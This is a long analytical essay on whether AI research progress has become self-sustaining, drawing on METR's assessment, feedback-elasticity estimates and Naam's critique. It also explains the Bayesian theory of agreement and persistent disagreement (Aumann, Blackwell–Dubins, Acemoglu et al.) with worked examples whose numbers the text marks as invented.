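The interviews support several explanations. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program but now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. dprkay notes that two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and that the public report redacts one researcher's favoured interpretation, describing it only as a "non-AI factor". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI.

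METR's account of the timing also implies a coincidence. If other factors caused much of the acceleration in late 2025, AI causes most of it now, and the pace has been constant in between, then the other factors must have faded at about the rate that AI's contribution grew. dprkay suggests instead that the acceleration was about 1.5-fold for much of 2026 and reached twofold only recently. That would avoid the coincidence and fit the self-acceleration view, since progress would still be speeding up. But dprkay also warns that the error bars are very wide and that the pattern may be noise.

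According to Naam's summary, the economists Garicano and Imas find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI. Even with diminishing returns, a company's progress can accelerate without any feedback loop if it increases its spending quickly enough.

Revenue roughly indicates whether spending has grown that quickly. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in 2026. The number of doublings per year therefore rose about 1.8-fold, from 1.7 in 2024 to 3 in 2026. If research spending had followed revenue, and each doubling of spending had added the same number of benchmark points, that alone would have produced an acceleration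 almost as large as METR's.

This explanation works less well for Anthropic. Its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so their combined revenue grew faster mainly because Anthropic made up a larger share of it. Steady tenfold growth doesn't explain why Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025.

dprkay reads an OpenAI chart as showing that AI usage at the 90th percentile of its researchers doubled in about five weeks to $7,500 a day. On the ordinary-progress view, this spending is one more input whose growth will have to slow when budgets run out. On the self-acceleration view, companies spend the money because AI has become good enough to do the work, and better models will do more for each dollar.

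### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

However METR divides the credit, its estimate describes a company whose inputs were growing. Cunningham and colleagues try to work out what would happen if those inputs stopped growing, using ECI points as the measure of capability. In those units, the feedback elasticity is:

feedback elasticity = effect of past discoveries + (ECI points gained from 1% better algorithms × percentage increase in research productivity per ECI point)

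Studies of past algorithmic progress estimate that the first part is below 1, so progress can sustain itself only if the loop through AI makes up the difference. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop would do this if one extra ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

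Suppose, using invented numbers, that past discoveries contribute 0.4 and that 1% better algorithms add 0.04 ECI points. At 15% per point, the AI loop contributes 0.04 × 15 = 0.6, which brings the total to exactly 1, the threshold. At 9% per point, it contributes 0.36, and the total is 0.76. The AI loop would then have to become about 1.7 times as strong (15 ÷ 9) to reach the threshold.

Naam says that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He and Cunningham and colleagues agree that it is currently too weak, and differ only about how much stronger it must become. A loop that needs to be 1.7 times as strong could sustain itself within a few generations of models, but one that needs to be ten times as strong might never do so.

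If the threshold stays at 15%, Naam's claim implies that each ECI point adds only 1.5% to 3% to research productivity. Over 16 points, about a year's gain at Anthropic's earlier pace, that compounds to between 1.3 and 1.6 times the output. At 9% per point, it compounds to about four times, the median that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026. Kwa's more cautious uplift of 2.5 over the same 16 points implies about 6% per point, so the loop would have to be about two and a half times as strong to reach the threshold. Much of the difference between the estimates could therefore come from how much people trust engineers' reports of their own productivity, which METR's first trial gave good reason to doubt.

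Naam could also reach his figure by assuming that ideas get harder to find at a faster rate. This would lower the first part of the elasticity and raise the threshold above 15%. In the invented example, suppose past discoveries contributed −0.8 instead of 0.4, meaning that better algorithms made further improvements much harder to find. A loop that added 9% per point would then have to be five times as strong to reach the threshold.

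Naam also separates autonomy from acceleration more sharply than many people on either side. He distinguishes five types of AI self-improvement, ranging from AI that makes human researchers more productive, through growing autonomy with diminishing returns, to a runaway loop. He sees progress on the first two types, in which AI helps researchers and strong models help train weaker ones. He expects fully autonomous self-improvement eventually, but doubts that it would become a runaway loop without a major conceptual breakthrough.

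Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration tentative and see ample evidence that the return on each ECI point has been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also say it might not happen, because progress in algorithms has so far depended on growing computing power, and shortages of electricity or capital could slow that growth. Naam accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

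## Can rational people who know each other's opinions disagree?

Anyone who follows the debate knows that Naam thinks AI's feedback loop is far too weak to sustain itself, and that Davidson thinks automation could make it strong enough. If each respects the other's judgement, the disagreement should make both reconsider, because the other may know something he does not. The game theorist Robert Aumann showed that, under certain assumptions, this reasoning rules out any disagreement between people who know each other's opinions.

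### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The two people have a common prior, so they would hold the same probabilities if they had the same information.
- Each of them updates by Bayes' rule on whatever he or she learns.
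- Their posteriors are common knowledge.

Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. If two analysts privately look up each other's forecasts, both know the two numbers, but neither knows that the other has looked. If they read the numbers aloud to each other, the numbers become common knowledge, even if neither explains the evidence behind them.

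Bonanno and Nehring (1997), in a survey also titled *Agreeing to Disagree*, give an example with seven possible laws of nature. Two scientists, here called Alice and Bob, agree on how likely each law is. They want to know whether a claim that holds under only some of the laws is true. Each runs a different experiment and knows which laws the other's experiment can tell apart.

| Law | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
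|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, in 32nds | 4 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Claim true under this law? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Alice's experiment gives result | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Bob's experiment gives result | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Alice and Bob both start with a probability of 24/32, or 75%. Suppose the true law is F, so the claim is false. Alice gets result 2, which leaves D, E and F, and her probability rises to 12/14, or 86%. Bob's result leaves C, E, F and G, and his probability falls to 15/21, or 71%.

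They now tell each other these numbers. Alice would have said 0% under law G, so Bob rules out G and moves to 15/17, or 88%. Bob would have said 9/11 under D, so Alice rules out D and moves to 7/9, or 78%. They then announce the new numbers. Under C, Alice would by now be certain of the claim, so Bob rules out C and also moves to 78%. Further announcements change nothing, and it is common knowledge that both are at 78%.

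Just before that last step, Bob's 88% was a weighted average of the numbers Alice might have held, which were 100% if the law was C and 78% if it was E or F. The proof of the theorem also uses such an average. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's probability for the claim is a and Bob's is b. Let S be the smallest set of laws that is commonly known to contain the true law. Alice's possible results divide S into groups, and her probability must be a in every group, or it would not be common knowledge. Her probability for the claim given S is a weighted average of her probabilities in these groups, so it is also a. By the same reasoning, Bob's probability given S is b. If they have a common prior, their probabilities given S must be equal, so a = b. If their priors differ, their probabilities given S can differ too, so a and b need not be equal.

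Alice and Bob agree on 78% for a false claim, which is worse than the 75% they began with. The theorem guarantees that they will agree, but their evidence can still mislead them. The theorem also implies that two people with a common prior who care only about their average winnings cannot have common knowledge that both expect to profit from a bet. So at least one of these assumptions must fail when people publicly bet against each other on AI progress, each expecting to profit.

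### How much do they have to say?

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that exchanges like Alice and Bob's always end in agreement. If two people with a common prior take turns announcing their probabilities, and only finitely many states of the world are possible, they eventually agree. They also showed that, for any number of rounds, there is a case in which both people keep repeating the same conflicting probabilities and agree only in the last round. Each repetition still carries information, because it rules out states in which the speaker would have announced a different probability.

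The probability two people agree on may differ from the one they would reach by pooling their evidence. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a coin in private and want to know the probability that the coins match. Both say 50%, though showing each other the coins would settle the question. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare when people state exact probabilities, because different evidence nearly always produces slightly different numbers, and these reveal the evidence. Rounding to "about 20%" hides those differences.

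*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives a condition under which agreement can be trusted. If each person's information adds less once the other's is known, two people who nearly agree are also close to the estimate they would reach by sharing everything. The coins fail this condition, and evidence about AI may fail it too. Neither a company's rate of progress nor the growth of its inputs is much use for estimating the feedback elasticity without the other. An analyst who knows only the first and an analyst who knows only the second could agree on a poor estimate, so they should exchange their evidence as well as their probabilities.

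Perhaps people disagree simply because agreement would take too long. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suspected this until he did the mathematics. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, showed that two people with a common prior need at most

1 / (δε²)

messages to bring their probabilities within ε of each other with a chance of at least 1 − δ. Coming within 25 points with a 75% chance takes at most 64 messages, and coming within 10 points with a 90% chance takes at most 1,000. The limit stays the same however much the two people know. A rational person cannot predict the direction of his or her next change of mind, so the probability wanders at random between 0 and 1. If it moves by about ε each time, it reaches one end after roughly 1/ε² moves.

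Aaronson found a way for people with limited ability to calculate to imitate this conversation, but the calculation required grows so steeply with the precision they want that he called the procedure impractical.

His paper also gives a simple way to tell real arguments from ideal ones. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice puts it at 90%. If they share a prior, Alice should expect Bob's estimate, after he hears hers, to be 90% on average. Few people who have argued about AI would expect that. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson (2004) point out that people in a dispute can usually predict whether the other person's next estimate will be above or below their own. This should be impossible if they differ only in the information they have.

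Cowen and Hanson also reviewed attempts to weaken Aumann's assumptions. If people are nearly sure of each other's honesty, their estimates can differ only slightly. If Mary has better eyesight than John, both have a reason to trust her description of a car, so the difference in eyesight doesn't explain why they would go on disagreeing. Even people who reason imperfectly should treat another person's conclusion as a second attempt at the same calculation. The common prior is the one assumption that cannot be weakened in this way.

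### Must rational people share a prior?

The usual argument for a common prior is that rational people's beliefs should differ only because they have different information. Cowen and Hanson give the example of jurors, whose verdicts should not depend on personal traits unrelated to the crime.

The economist Stephen Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists accept that tastes are personal but not that probabilities are. The standard theory of rational choice, which the statistician Leonard Savage developed, derives both from the individual's own choices and doesn't require two people to share either. Cowen and Hanson also attribute to Morris the argument that when a situation has several equilibria (patterns of behaviour that would each persist if everyone expected it), people could reasonably start with different ideas about which one will prevail.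 Cowen and Hanson reply that within any one equilibrium, the participants share a prior.

Their broader reply is that some priors have to be ruled out as irrational. Evidence rarely settles a question completely, so if every prior is rational, almost every belief is too. This is a good objection to the view that every prior is rational, but it doesn't show that only one is. Aaronson thinks some priors are more rational than others, but he calls the common-prior assumption "fundamentally misguided" because nothing in physics, biology or mathematics seems to determine a single correct prior. A rule that favours simple explanations, for example, gives different answers depending on the language used to measure simplicity.

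Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, approached the problem by asking where priors come from. He imagines that each person also has a pre-prior, a set of beliefs about how people came to have their priors. His condition for two people is

q₁(E | p₁, p₂) = p₁(E)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two people's priors, and q₁ is the first person's pre-prior. The condition means that the first person's prior for an event E should equal the probability they would give E if they started from their pre-prior and then learned which priors both people had received.

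The invented believer starts at 60% and the sceptic at 5%. Suppose the believer accepts that genes and upbringing could just as easily have given them each other's priors, whatever the truth about AI. Then learning who received which prior tells him nothing about AI, so his pre-prior should give the same probability in both cases. But Hanson's condition requires it to give 60% if he received the optimistic prior and 5% if he received the pessimistic one. He can escape the contradiction only by claiming that the process that shaped his prior tracked the truth about AI and that the sceptic's did not. People with different priors must therefore also disagree about how those priors arose, and Hanson thinks they can rarely justify that disagreement.

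Hanson would count what people learned in a machine learning or economics career as information they can share, so he would not accept the career as a reason to trust their own prior. Aaronson had already answered an earlier version of Hanson's argument by distinguishing between working out what you would believe with someone else's prior and actually believing it. The argument also leads to a regress, because anyone who corrects a prior for having an arbitrary origin must rely on other beliefs that arbitrary processes also shaped. Hanson's argument is strongest against people who can give no reason for their prior except temperament. It gives them grounds for less confidence but doesn't determine what their new prior should be.

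Cowen and Hanson think people disagree mostly because each believes, without much evidence, that they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. People criticise this kind of self-flattery in others, so Cowen and Hanson call most disagreement dishonest. They mean that people break the standards they apply to everyone else, usually by deceiving themselves rather than by lying.

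The accusation may fit some of the dispute over AI, where employees have a stake in their company's success and critics have a reputation for scepticism to protect. But Cowen and Hanson infer people's standards from their complaints about others, and they admit it is hard to check their claim that hardly any two people reach full agreement. They also allow for honest disagreements unrelated to self-regard. The dispute over whether ideas will get harder to find in AI research, as they did in agriculture and semiconductors, could be one.

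### What another person's opinion is worth

People without a common prior need not agree, but they still have reason to consider each other's opinions. In *Polarization and Disagreement* (2026), the philosopher Leah Henderson treats another juror's verdict as evidence and argues that no single rule determines how far a juror should move towards it. The strength of this evidence, like any other, is measured by its Bayes factor.

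Suppose an AI company's employee tells the sceptic, who is at 5%, that progress is becoming self-sustaining. If she thinks he would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false (both figures are invented), the Bayes factor is 1.5, and she moves to 7%. If she thinks he would say so only 10% of the time if it were false, the factor is 9, and she moves to 32%. The weight his statement deserves depends on how much he knows that she doesn't and on how well he judges it. There is reason for caution about his judgment, because developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Ten employees who have all seen the same internal chart also deserve much less weight than ten independent witnesses.

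### An insider and an outside sceptic

People inside and outside AI companies usually differ in both information and priors. Suppose an insider starts out 60% confident that AI progress is self-sustaining, and a sceptic 5%. The insider has seen internal records with a Bayes factor of 6 in favour of the hypothesis. The sceptic has studied other companies and found evidence with a factor of 1/2, meaning that it was twice as likely if the hypothesis was false. If the two bodies of evidence are independent, pooling them gives a factor of 3. The table compares this pair with a second pair who have the same two bodies of evidence but share a prior of 30%. All the numbers are invented.

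| | Insider | Sceptic | Insider, common prior | Sceptic, common prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 60% | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| After own evidence | 90% | 3% | 72% | 18% |
| After sharing all evidence | 82% | 14% | 56% | 56% |

Talking removes the whole disagreement if the insider and the sceptic have a common prior, but if their priors differ, it narrows the gap only from 87 points to 68. Before the conversation, the insider's odds are 342 times the sceptic's. Differences in evidence account for a factor of 12 (6 divided by 1/2), and differences in priors for the remaining 28.5. Once they share all their evidence, the factor of 12 disappears and the 28.5 stays, as it did when the believer and the sceptic read the same result. If they know each other's priors, neither will be surprised that they still disagree. Hanson's argument might persuade one of them to adopt a different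 prior, but no amount of shared evidence requires that.

Different priors also make it harder to share information. If the insider can reveal only his conclusion, 90%, the sceptic has to infer how strong his evidence was. If she knows he started at 60%, she divides his new odds by his old ones (9 ÷ 1.5) and recovers the factor of 6. If she wrongly thinks he started at 80%, she infers a factor of only 2.25 and raises her own probability to about 6% instead of 14%. It would be much easier to learn from an insider who wrote down his probability before seeing the records.

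Readers of METR's assessment have the same difficulty. METR saw the evidence that Anthropic removed, and if everyone shared a prior, METR's conclusions could largely stand in for that evidence. But readers who don't know what METR's staff believed beforehand can't tell how much that evidence affected the estimate.

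## When does shared evidence bring different starting beliefs together?

After sharing all their evidence, the insider was at 82% and the sceptic at 14%, but they had only two bodies of evidence between them. METR, Epoch AI and the companies keep publishing results, and a long enough run of shared data can outweigh a difference in priors. Probability theorists have proved several versions of this claim, each of which depends on what the two people thought possible at the start.

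### A finite list of hypotheses

Savage proved a simple convergence result in 1954. As *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* describes it, a finite number of investigators choose among a finite list of statistical hypotheses while watching the same growing series of random observations. If the true hypothesis is on the list and every investigator starts by giving it a probability above zero, they all become nearly certain of it and so agree. Savage offered this as a partial reply to statisticians who complained that personal probabilities made statistics subjective.

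The result follows from Bayes' rule. The believer's odds stay 28.5 times the sceptic's however much evidence they share. But observations fit the true hypothesis better on average than they fit its rivals, so the combined Bayes factor in its favour grows without limit. Once the sceptic's odds reach 1,000 to 1, the believer's are 28,500 to 1, and both are at least 99.9% sure.

The table shows how long this takes if the observations are independent and each has a Bayes factor of 3 in favour of self-sustaining progress. The priors and the Bayes factor are invented.

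| Prior | After 3 observations | After 6 | After 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 98% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 5% | 59% | 97% | over 99.99% |
| One in a million | 0.003% | 0.07% | 61% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each observation has a Bayes factor of 3, someone who starts at one in a million needs 13 observations to pass even odds, because 3¹² is about 530,000 and 3¹³ is about 1.6 million. The number needed is the logarithm of the odds against the hypothesis divided by the logarithm of the Bayes factor. A tiny prior therefore delays learning by less than one might expect, as long as the evidence is strong. With a Bayes factor of 1.2, the same person would need 76 observations, and the sceptic at 5% would need 17.

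A person who assigns a hypothesis a prior probability of zero and follows Bayes' rule will keep it at zero whatever experiments show, because zero multiplied by any Bayes factor is still zero.

The observations must also be independent, so thirteen articles about METR's assessment of Anthropic count roughly as one observation. If one independent result with a Bayes factor of 3 appeared every three months, the person who started at one in a million would take more than three years to pass even odds.

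### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Savage's result needs a finite list of possibilities, but the feedback elasticity could take any of infinitely many values. In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general theorem about two people who watch the same endless stream of data. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* points out that the theorem reverses Aumann's assumptions, because the two people have different priors but share all their information.

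The condition is absolute continuity. Let P and Q be the two people's probabilities. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if

P(A) = 0 implies Q(A) = 0, for every event A

In other words, the person with probabilities P rules out nothing that the other thinks possible. The theorem measures disagreement by the largest gap between their probabilities for any event, including events in the distant future. After n observations, this distance is

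dₙ = the largest value of |P(A | first n observations) − Q(A | first n observations)|

Suppose two people start with probability distributions P and Q over the same sequence of observations. Let dₙ be the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any future event after seeing the first n observations. It is 0 when they agree completely and 1 when one is certain of something the other thinks impossible. Blackwell and Dubins proved that if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that Q gives probability 0 to every event that P does, then Q gives probability 1 to dₙ shrinking to zero. If P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q, both people expect their opinions to merge.

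QuantEcon illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. A sceptic initially gives the next toss an 11% chance of heads, and an optimist gives it 89%. Neither rules out any bias between 0 and 1. In a simulation where the coin lands heads 65% of the time, the sceptic's forecast for the next toss is about 63.5% after 600 tosses, and the optimist's is about 64.7%. The distance dₙ has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23.

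The proof uses the ratio of the probabilities that the two people's priors gave the data so far. When absolute continuity holds, this ratio settles at a fixed number. In the coin example, the optimist's prior ends up giving the data about 76 times the probability that the sceptic's does. Once the ratio has settled, further tosses no longer favour either person's forecasts, which can happen only if the forecasts are almost the same.

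Suppose one person is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time, and another is certain that it does so 75% of the time. Their forecasts for the next toss will differ by 45 points after any number of tosses. Both accept that any finite run of heads and tails could happen, so no toss ever contradicts either of them. But over an infinite sequence of tosses, each gives zero probability to the share of heads that the other expects. In *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, Zaffora Blando describes absolute continuity as one person being at least as dogmatic as the other. If a coin is fair, the opinions of someone who starts with a 25% probability that it is fair and a 75% probability that it lands heads a third of the time will merge with those of someone who is certain that it is fair.

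Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) show in *Merging and Testing Opinions* that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging as well as sufficient, at least when probabilities add up correctly over infinitely many events. Savage's axioms of choice don't require probabilities to add up this way, so two people can satisfy all of them, start with opinions that meet the absolute continuity condition and still disagree forever.

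Pomatto and colleagues also connect merging to exposing bluffers. Suppose a tester says in advance which results would discredit each possible forecast, and an expert then announces a forecast. If the expert may announce any forecast that Savage's axioms allow, someone who knows nothing can probably pass any test that an honest expert would expect to pass. If the expert must choose a forecast for which merging holds, the tester can design a test that catches at least some bluffers.

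### No deadline, and no outside guarantee

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't say how fast beliefs merge. In QuantEcon's coin example, with heads at 65%, the average distance between the two people's beliefs is 0.52 after 100 tosses, 0.18 after 1,000 and 0.06 after 10,000. Halving it takes about four times as much data. Merging is slowest when one of the two people thought the truth very unlikely. In simulations where the coin's bias was drawn from the sceptic's prior, the slowest cases were coins that landed heads less than 0.4% of the time, because the optimist had given such coins almost no probability. The expected distance can even grow at first. In a case QuantEcon constructs, the distance starts at 0.2. After one observation, its expected value is 0.23 under one person's beliefs and 0.3 under the other's, and after the next observation it falls to zero.

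The guarantee also holds only according to the agents' own probabilities. QuantEcon describes one person who is sure that a coin doesn't favour heads and thinks every probability of heads up to 50% equally likely, and another who thinks every probability from 0 to 100% equally likely. The theorem applies only from the first person's point of view, so the first is certain that their beliefs will merge, while the second gives merging a 50% chance. If the coin does favour heads, the second person learns this but the first never can, and the distance between their beliefs approaches 1. The first person is certain of eventual agreement only because they have ruled out a bias towards heads, so their certainty gives an outsider no evidence about the coin. The philosopher John Earman complained that the phrase "almost surely", which mathematicians attach to such theorems, can be "a rug under which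 some unpleasant facts are swept".

People can also nearly agree about what they will see soon and still disagree about the long run. Suppose one analyst thinks a measurement fluctuates around zero forever, while another expects an upward bias that fades slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of measurements. In QuantEcon's version of this example, their probabilities for the next result differ by at most about 8 points after 100 measurements and by less than 1 point after 10,000. But the distance between their probabilities for the whole future stays at 1, the maximum, because the small biases keep adding up. Two observers of AI could likewise make nearly identical forecasts of next year's benchmark scores and still disagree strongly about whether progress will eventually sustain itself.

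All these results assume that people are sure of what they have observed. Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, extends the theorem to some kinds of uncertain evidence but finds that merging generally fails for other kinds.

### Are most priors compatible?

Absolute continuity seems a modest requirement when the list of possibilities is finite, since people only have to avoid being dogmatic. The economists Miller and Sanchirico argued that it is not modest when there are infinitely many possibilities. In *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997), they imagine drawing two people at random from a population and showing both the same endless sequence of zeros and ones. Under a very broad definition of a random draw, there is no chance that the two will come to agree even about the next digit. Almost always, one of them is certain that the sequence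 belongs to a set that the other considers impossible.

AI researchers and economists learn much of the same statistics, read the same papers and often use the same curves, so their priors are far more likely to be compatible than Miller and Sanchirico's pair, which was drawn at random from all mathematically possible priors. The result shows that this compatibility has to come from what people already share, because Bayes' rule doesn't produce it. Miller and Sanchirico drew a similar conclusion and asked theorists to state their assumptions about people's beliefs openly and base them on evidence about how people behave, ideally from experiments.

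Zaffora Blando shows that if two people have priors a computer could calculate, their beliefs will merge with shared evidence if they agree on which data streams count as random. This holds under nearly all the standard definitions of randomness. Agreeing on which streams are random means expecting the same statistical regularities in the long run, such as the share of heads settling at a particular value. It doesn't require the two people to assign those regularities the same probabilities.

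Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, ask what happens when the condition holds only partly. They suppose that two people agree on which finite sets of data are possible but may disagree about what is possible in the long run. Any person's probabilities P can then be split into two parts:

P = δPₐ + (1 − δ)Pₛ

One person's probabilities P can be written as δPₐ + (1 − δ)Pₛ, where δ is a number from 0 to 1. Pₐ is absolutely continuous with respect to the other person's probabilities, and Pₛ is concentrated on possibilities that the other person has ruled out. Nielsen and Stewart prove that the first person must give probability δ to consensus and 1 − δ to polarization, where polarization means that the distance between the two people's probabilities approaches 1. Intermediate outcomes, such as a distance that settles at 0.6, have probability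 zero. The proof treats P as the result of tossing a coin with bias δ. If the coin selects Pₐ, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies. If it selects Pₛ, the other person has given zero probability to something true, and no evidence can correct that.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open-minded analyst gives a 30% probability to an elasticity above 1, and a second analyst gives it zero but otherwise allows the same possibilities. The open-minded analyst should see a 70% chance that the two will agree in the long run and a 30% chance that they will end up as far apart as possible. The second analyst should be certain that they will agree. Nielsen and Stewart's law also assumes that the evidence eventually settles every question, which may not hold here, since nobody has yet observed AI progress with outside inputs held fixed.

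Nielsen and Stewart also deny that rationality requires absolute continuity. They argue that nobody has explained whose probabilities a person's prior ought to be compatible with, and that when there are infinitely many possibilities, no single prior can serve as the standard for all others. The condition also doesn't measure how close two opinions are. Two people at 99% and 1% can satisfy it, but two people at one in a million and zero cannot.

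This is a good argument against treating lasting disagreement as proof that someone has been irrational, but a weaker defence of any particular choice to assign zero probability. Some of these choices are harmless. Someone who spreads their probability smoothly over all elasticities from 0 to 2 gives zero probability to exactly 1.1, but can still learn that the elasticity is very close to 1.1. Giving zero probability to a whole range, such as every value above 1, is harmful because no amount of data can then move any probability into it.

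### Zeros built into models of AI progress

Few people in the dispute over AI would say that they give either view a probability of zero. Naam doesn't call a runaway loop impossible, and Eth and Davidson don't call it inevitable. Zeros are more likely to enter through a model. A common way to model research is

pace of improvement = R^λ × A^φ

Here A is the level of algorithms and R is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ measures how much the pace rises with more effort, and φ, one of the two parts of the feedback elasticity, is the effect of past discoveries.

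One modeller might take R to be the number of human researchers, which grows for reasons outside the model, and fix φ below 1, as it has been in other industries. The elasticity then equals φ, so no evidence can move it to 1 or above. If progress speeds up, the modeller can attribute this only to faster growth in research effort or to a one-off gain. The history of other industries is a good reason to think φ is below 1, but it provides little evidence about a loop in which the product of research does the research. By leaving that loop out, the modeller gives it a probability of zero without arguing against it.

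A modeller on the other side might assume that AI will take over all research, so that algorithms twice as good let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. R is then proportional to A, and the elasticity becomes λ + φ. If the modeller also assumes that doubling the researchers doubles the pace of research (λ = 1) and that past discoveries help at least slightly (φ above 0), full automation must produce an explosion. Data can then change the modeller's mind about when full automation will arrive but not about what will follow.

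Either assumption about λ and φ could be wrong. Greenblatt's rule puts λ at 0.55 when computing power stays the same. If φ, the contribution from past discoveries, is 0.4, as in the earlier invented example, full automation would bring the elasticity to 0.95, just below the threshold. If φ is 0.5, the elasticity would be 1.05, just above it. Someone who gives all these values some probability can learn from the data, and so can someone who gives both models a probability above zero.

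People can also assign zero probability to an explosion without noticing, by using a model that excludes it. An analyst may privately think an explosion has a 10% chance, then base a published forecast on such a model. Readers who compare these forecasts will see a disagreement that new evidence never changes, even if the forecasters themselves would change their minds. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by trying to estimate the elasticity rather than fixing it in advance.

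### Why early data change little

Removing the zeros makes merging possible, but it could still take years, because steady and accelerating growth look alike at first. Suppose that on the ordinary-progress view, algorithms will keep doubling in quality every 12 months, as growing inputs offset diminishing returns. On the self-acceleration view, the first doubling also takes 12 months, but each later one takes about 7% less time than the last, as happens with an elasticity of 1.1 and fixed inputs. Analysts measure the total improvement once a year, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of half a doubling. These numbers are all invented. The table shows what happens if the self-acceleration view is right and every measurement exactly matches its prediction.

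| Year | Doublings if steady | Doublings if accelerating | Combined Bayes factor | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60% | 5% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.07 | 1.01 | 60% | 5% |
| 3 | 3 | 3.24 | 1.1 | 63% | 6% |
| 4 | 4 | 4.50 | 1.9 | 74% | 9% |
| 5 | 5 | 5.88 | 8.8 | 93% | 32% |
| 6 | 6 | 7.41 | 480 | 99.9% | 96% |

For the first three years, the data barely change what the believer and the sceptic think. After four years, the two are further apart than when they began. Nearly all the useful evidence arrives in the fifth and sixth years, by which time algorithms are about 170 times as good as at the start. Both people reason perfectly from the evidence throughout, and neither ever gives the other's view a probability of zero.

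The delay depends on how far the elasticity is above 1. With an elasticity of 1.5, the accelerating curve would be about three doublings ahead by the end of the third year, and the sceptic would by then be almost certain that research was accelerating itself. With an elasticity just above 1, the acceleration could look like ordinary progress for years.

Real data are harder to interpret than this example. Analysts don't know the starting pace, so they must estimate it from the same measurements, and a slightly higher steady rate can look like the early part of an accelerating curve. Changing inputs and one-off gains make the problem harder. Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate from its curve fits.

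The self-acceleration view also includes the belief that progress will soon become self-sustaining but has not yet done so, a possibility that Cunningham and colleagues leave open. Until it does, someone who expects this change and someone who does not could predict exactly the same pace of progress. Every measurement of that pace would then have a Bayes factor of 1 and leave their probabilities unchanged. To tell the two views apart sooner, analysts would need to measure how quickly the feedback loop is strengthening.

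## What if observers doubt how the signals of AI progress are produced?

Savage's investigators disagree about which hypothesis is true but agree on how probable each observation would be under each one. People who follow AI often don't agree on those probabilities. When a company reports that its new model has beaten the previous trend, some readers wonder how often companies would report such results even if progress were ordinary. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that this kind of doubt can keep people disagreeing forever, even if they see the same data, follow Bayes' rule and give nothing a probability of zero.

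### Why more data stop helping

Suppose two people watch the same endless sequence of yes/no signals. A signal is "yes" if a company's latest flagship model scored above the trend line from its earlier models. Under each hypothesis, the signals are independent and have a fixed probability of being "yes", called the yes rate here.

In the classical setting, both people know how likely a yes is under each hypothesis. If that probability is 2/3 under self-acceleration and 1/3 under ordinary progress, every yes doubles the odds of self-acceleration and every no halves them. After 20 yeses and 10 noes, the Bayes factor is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and it keeps growing as more signals arrive in that ratio.

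Acemoglu and colleagues suppose instead that nobody knows the yes rates. Each person has two curves, f_S and f_O. The height of f_S at p measures how plausible they find a yes rate of p if progress is self-sustaining, and the height of f_O measures the same if progress is ordinary. Both curves stay above zero at every rate between 0 and 100%, so each person thinks any rate could occur under either hypothesis.

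If the yes rate is p, a run of n signals with k yeses has probability p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Someone who doesn't know p has to average this expression over all possible rates, using f_S as the weights for self-acceleration and f_O for ordinary progress. The expression peaks where p equals the observed share of yeses, and the peak gets narrower as n grows. After enough signals, only rates very close to the long-run share, ρ, contribute to the average. The average under self-acceleration is then roughly f_S(ρ) times the area under the peak, and the average under ordinary progress is f_O(ρ) times the same area. The area cancels when Bayes' rule divides one by the other:

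limiting odds = prior odds × f_S(ρ) / f_O(ρ)

For someone whose prior probability is π, this is the same as

limiting probability = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π) / π) × (f_O(ρ) / f_S(ρ)))

The formula no longer contains the number of signals. A long run of yeses and noes can teach people only the value of ρ. Whether that value fits self-acceleration or ordinary progress better depends on the curves they started with.

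### Two analysts who never agree

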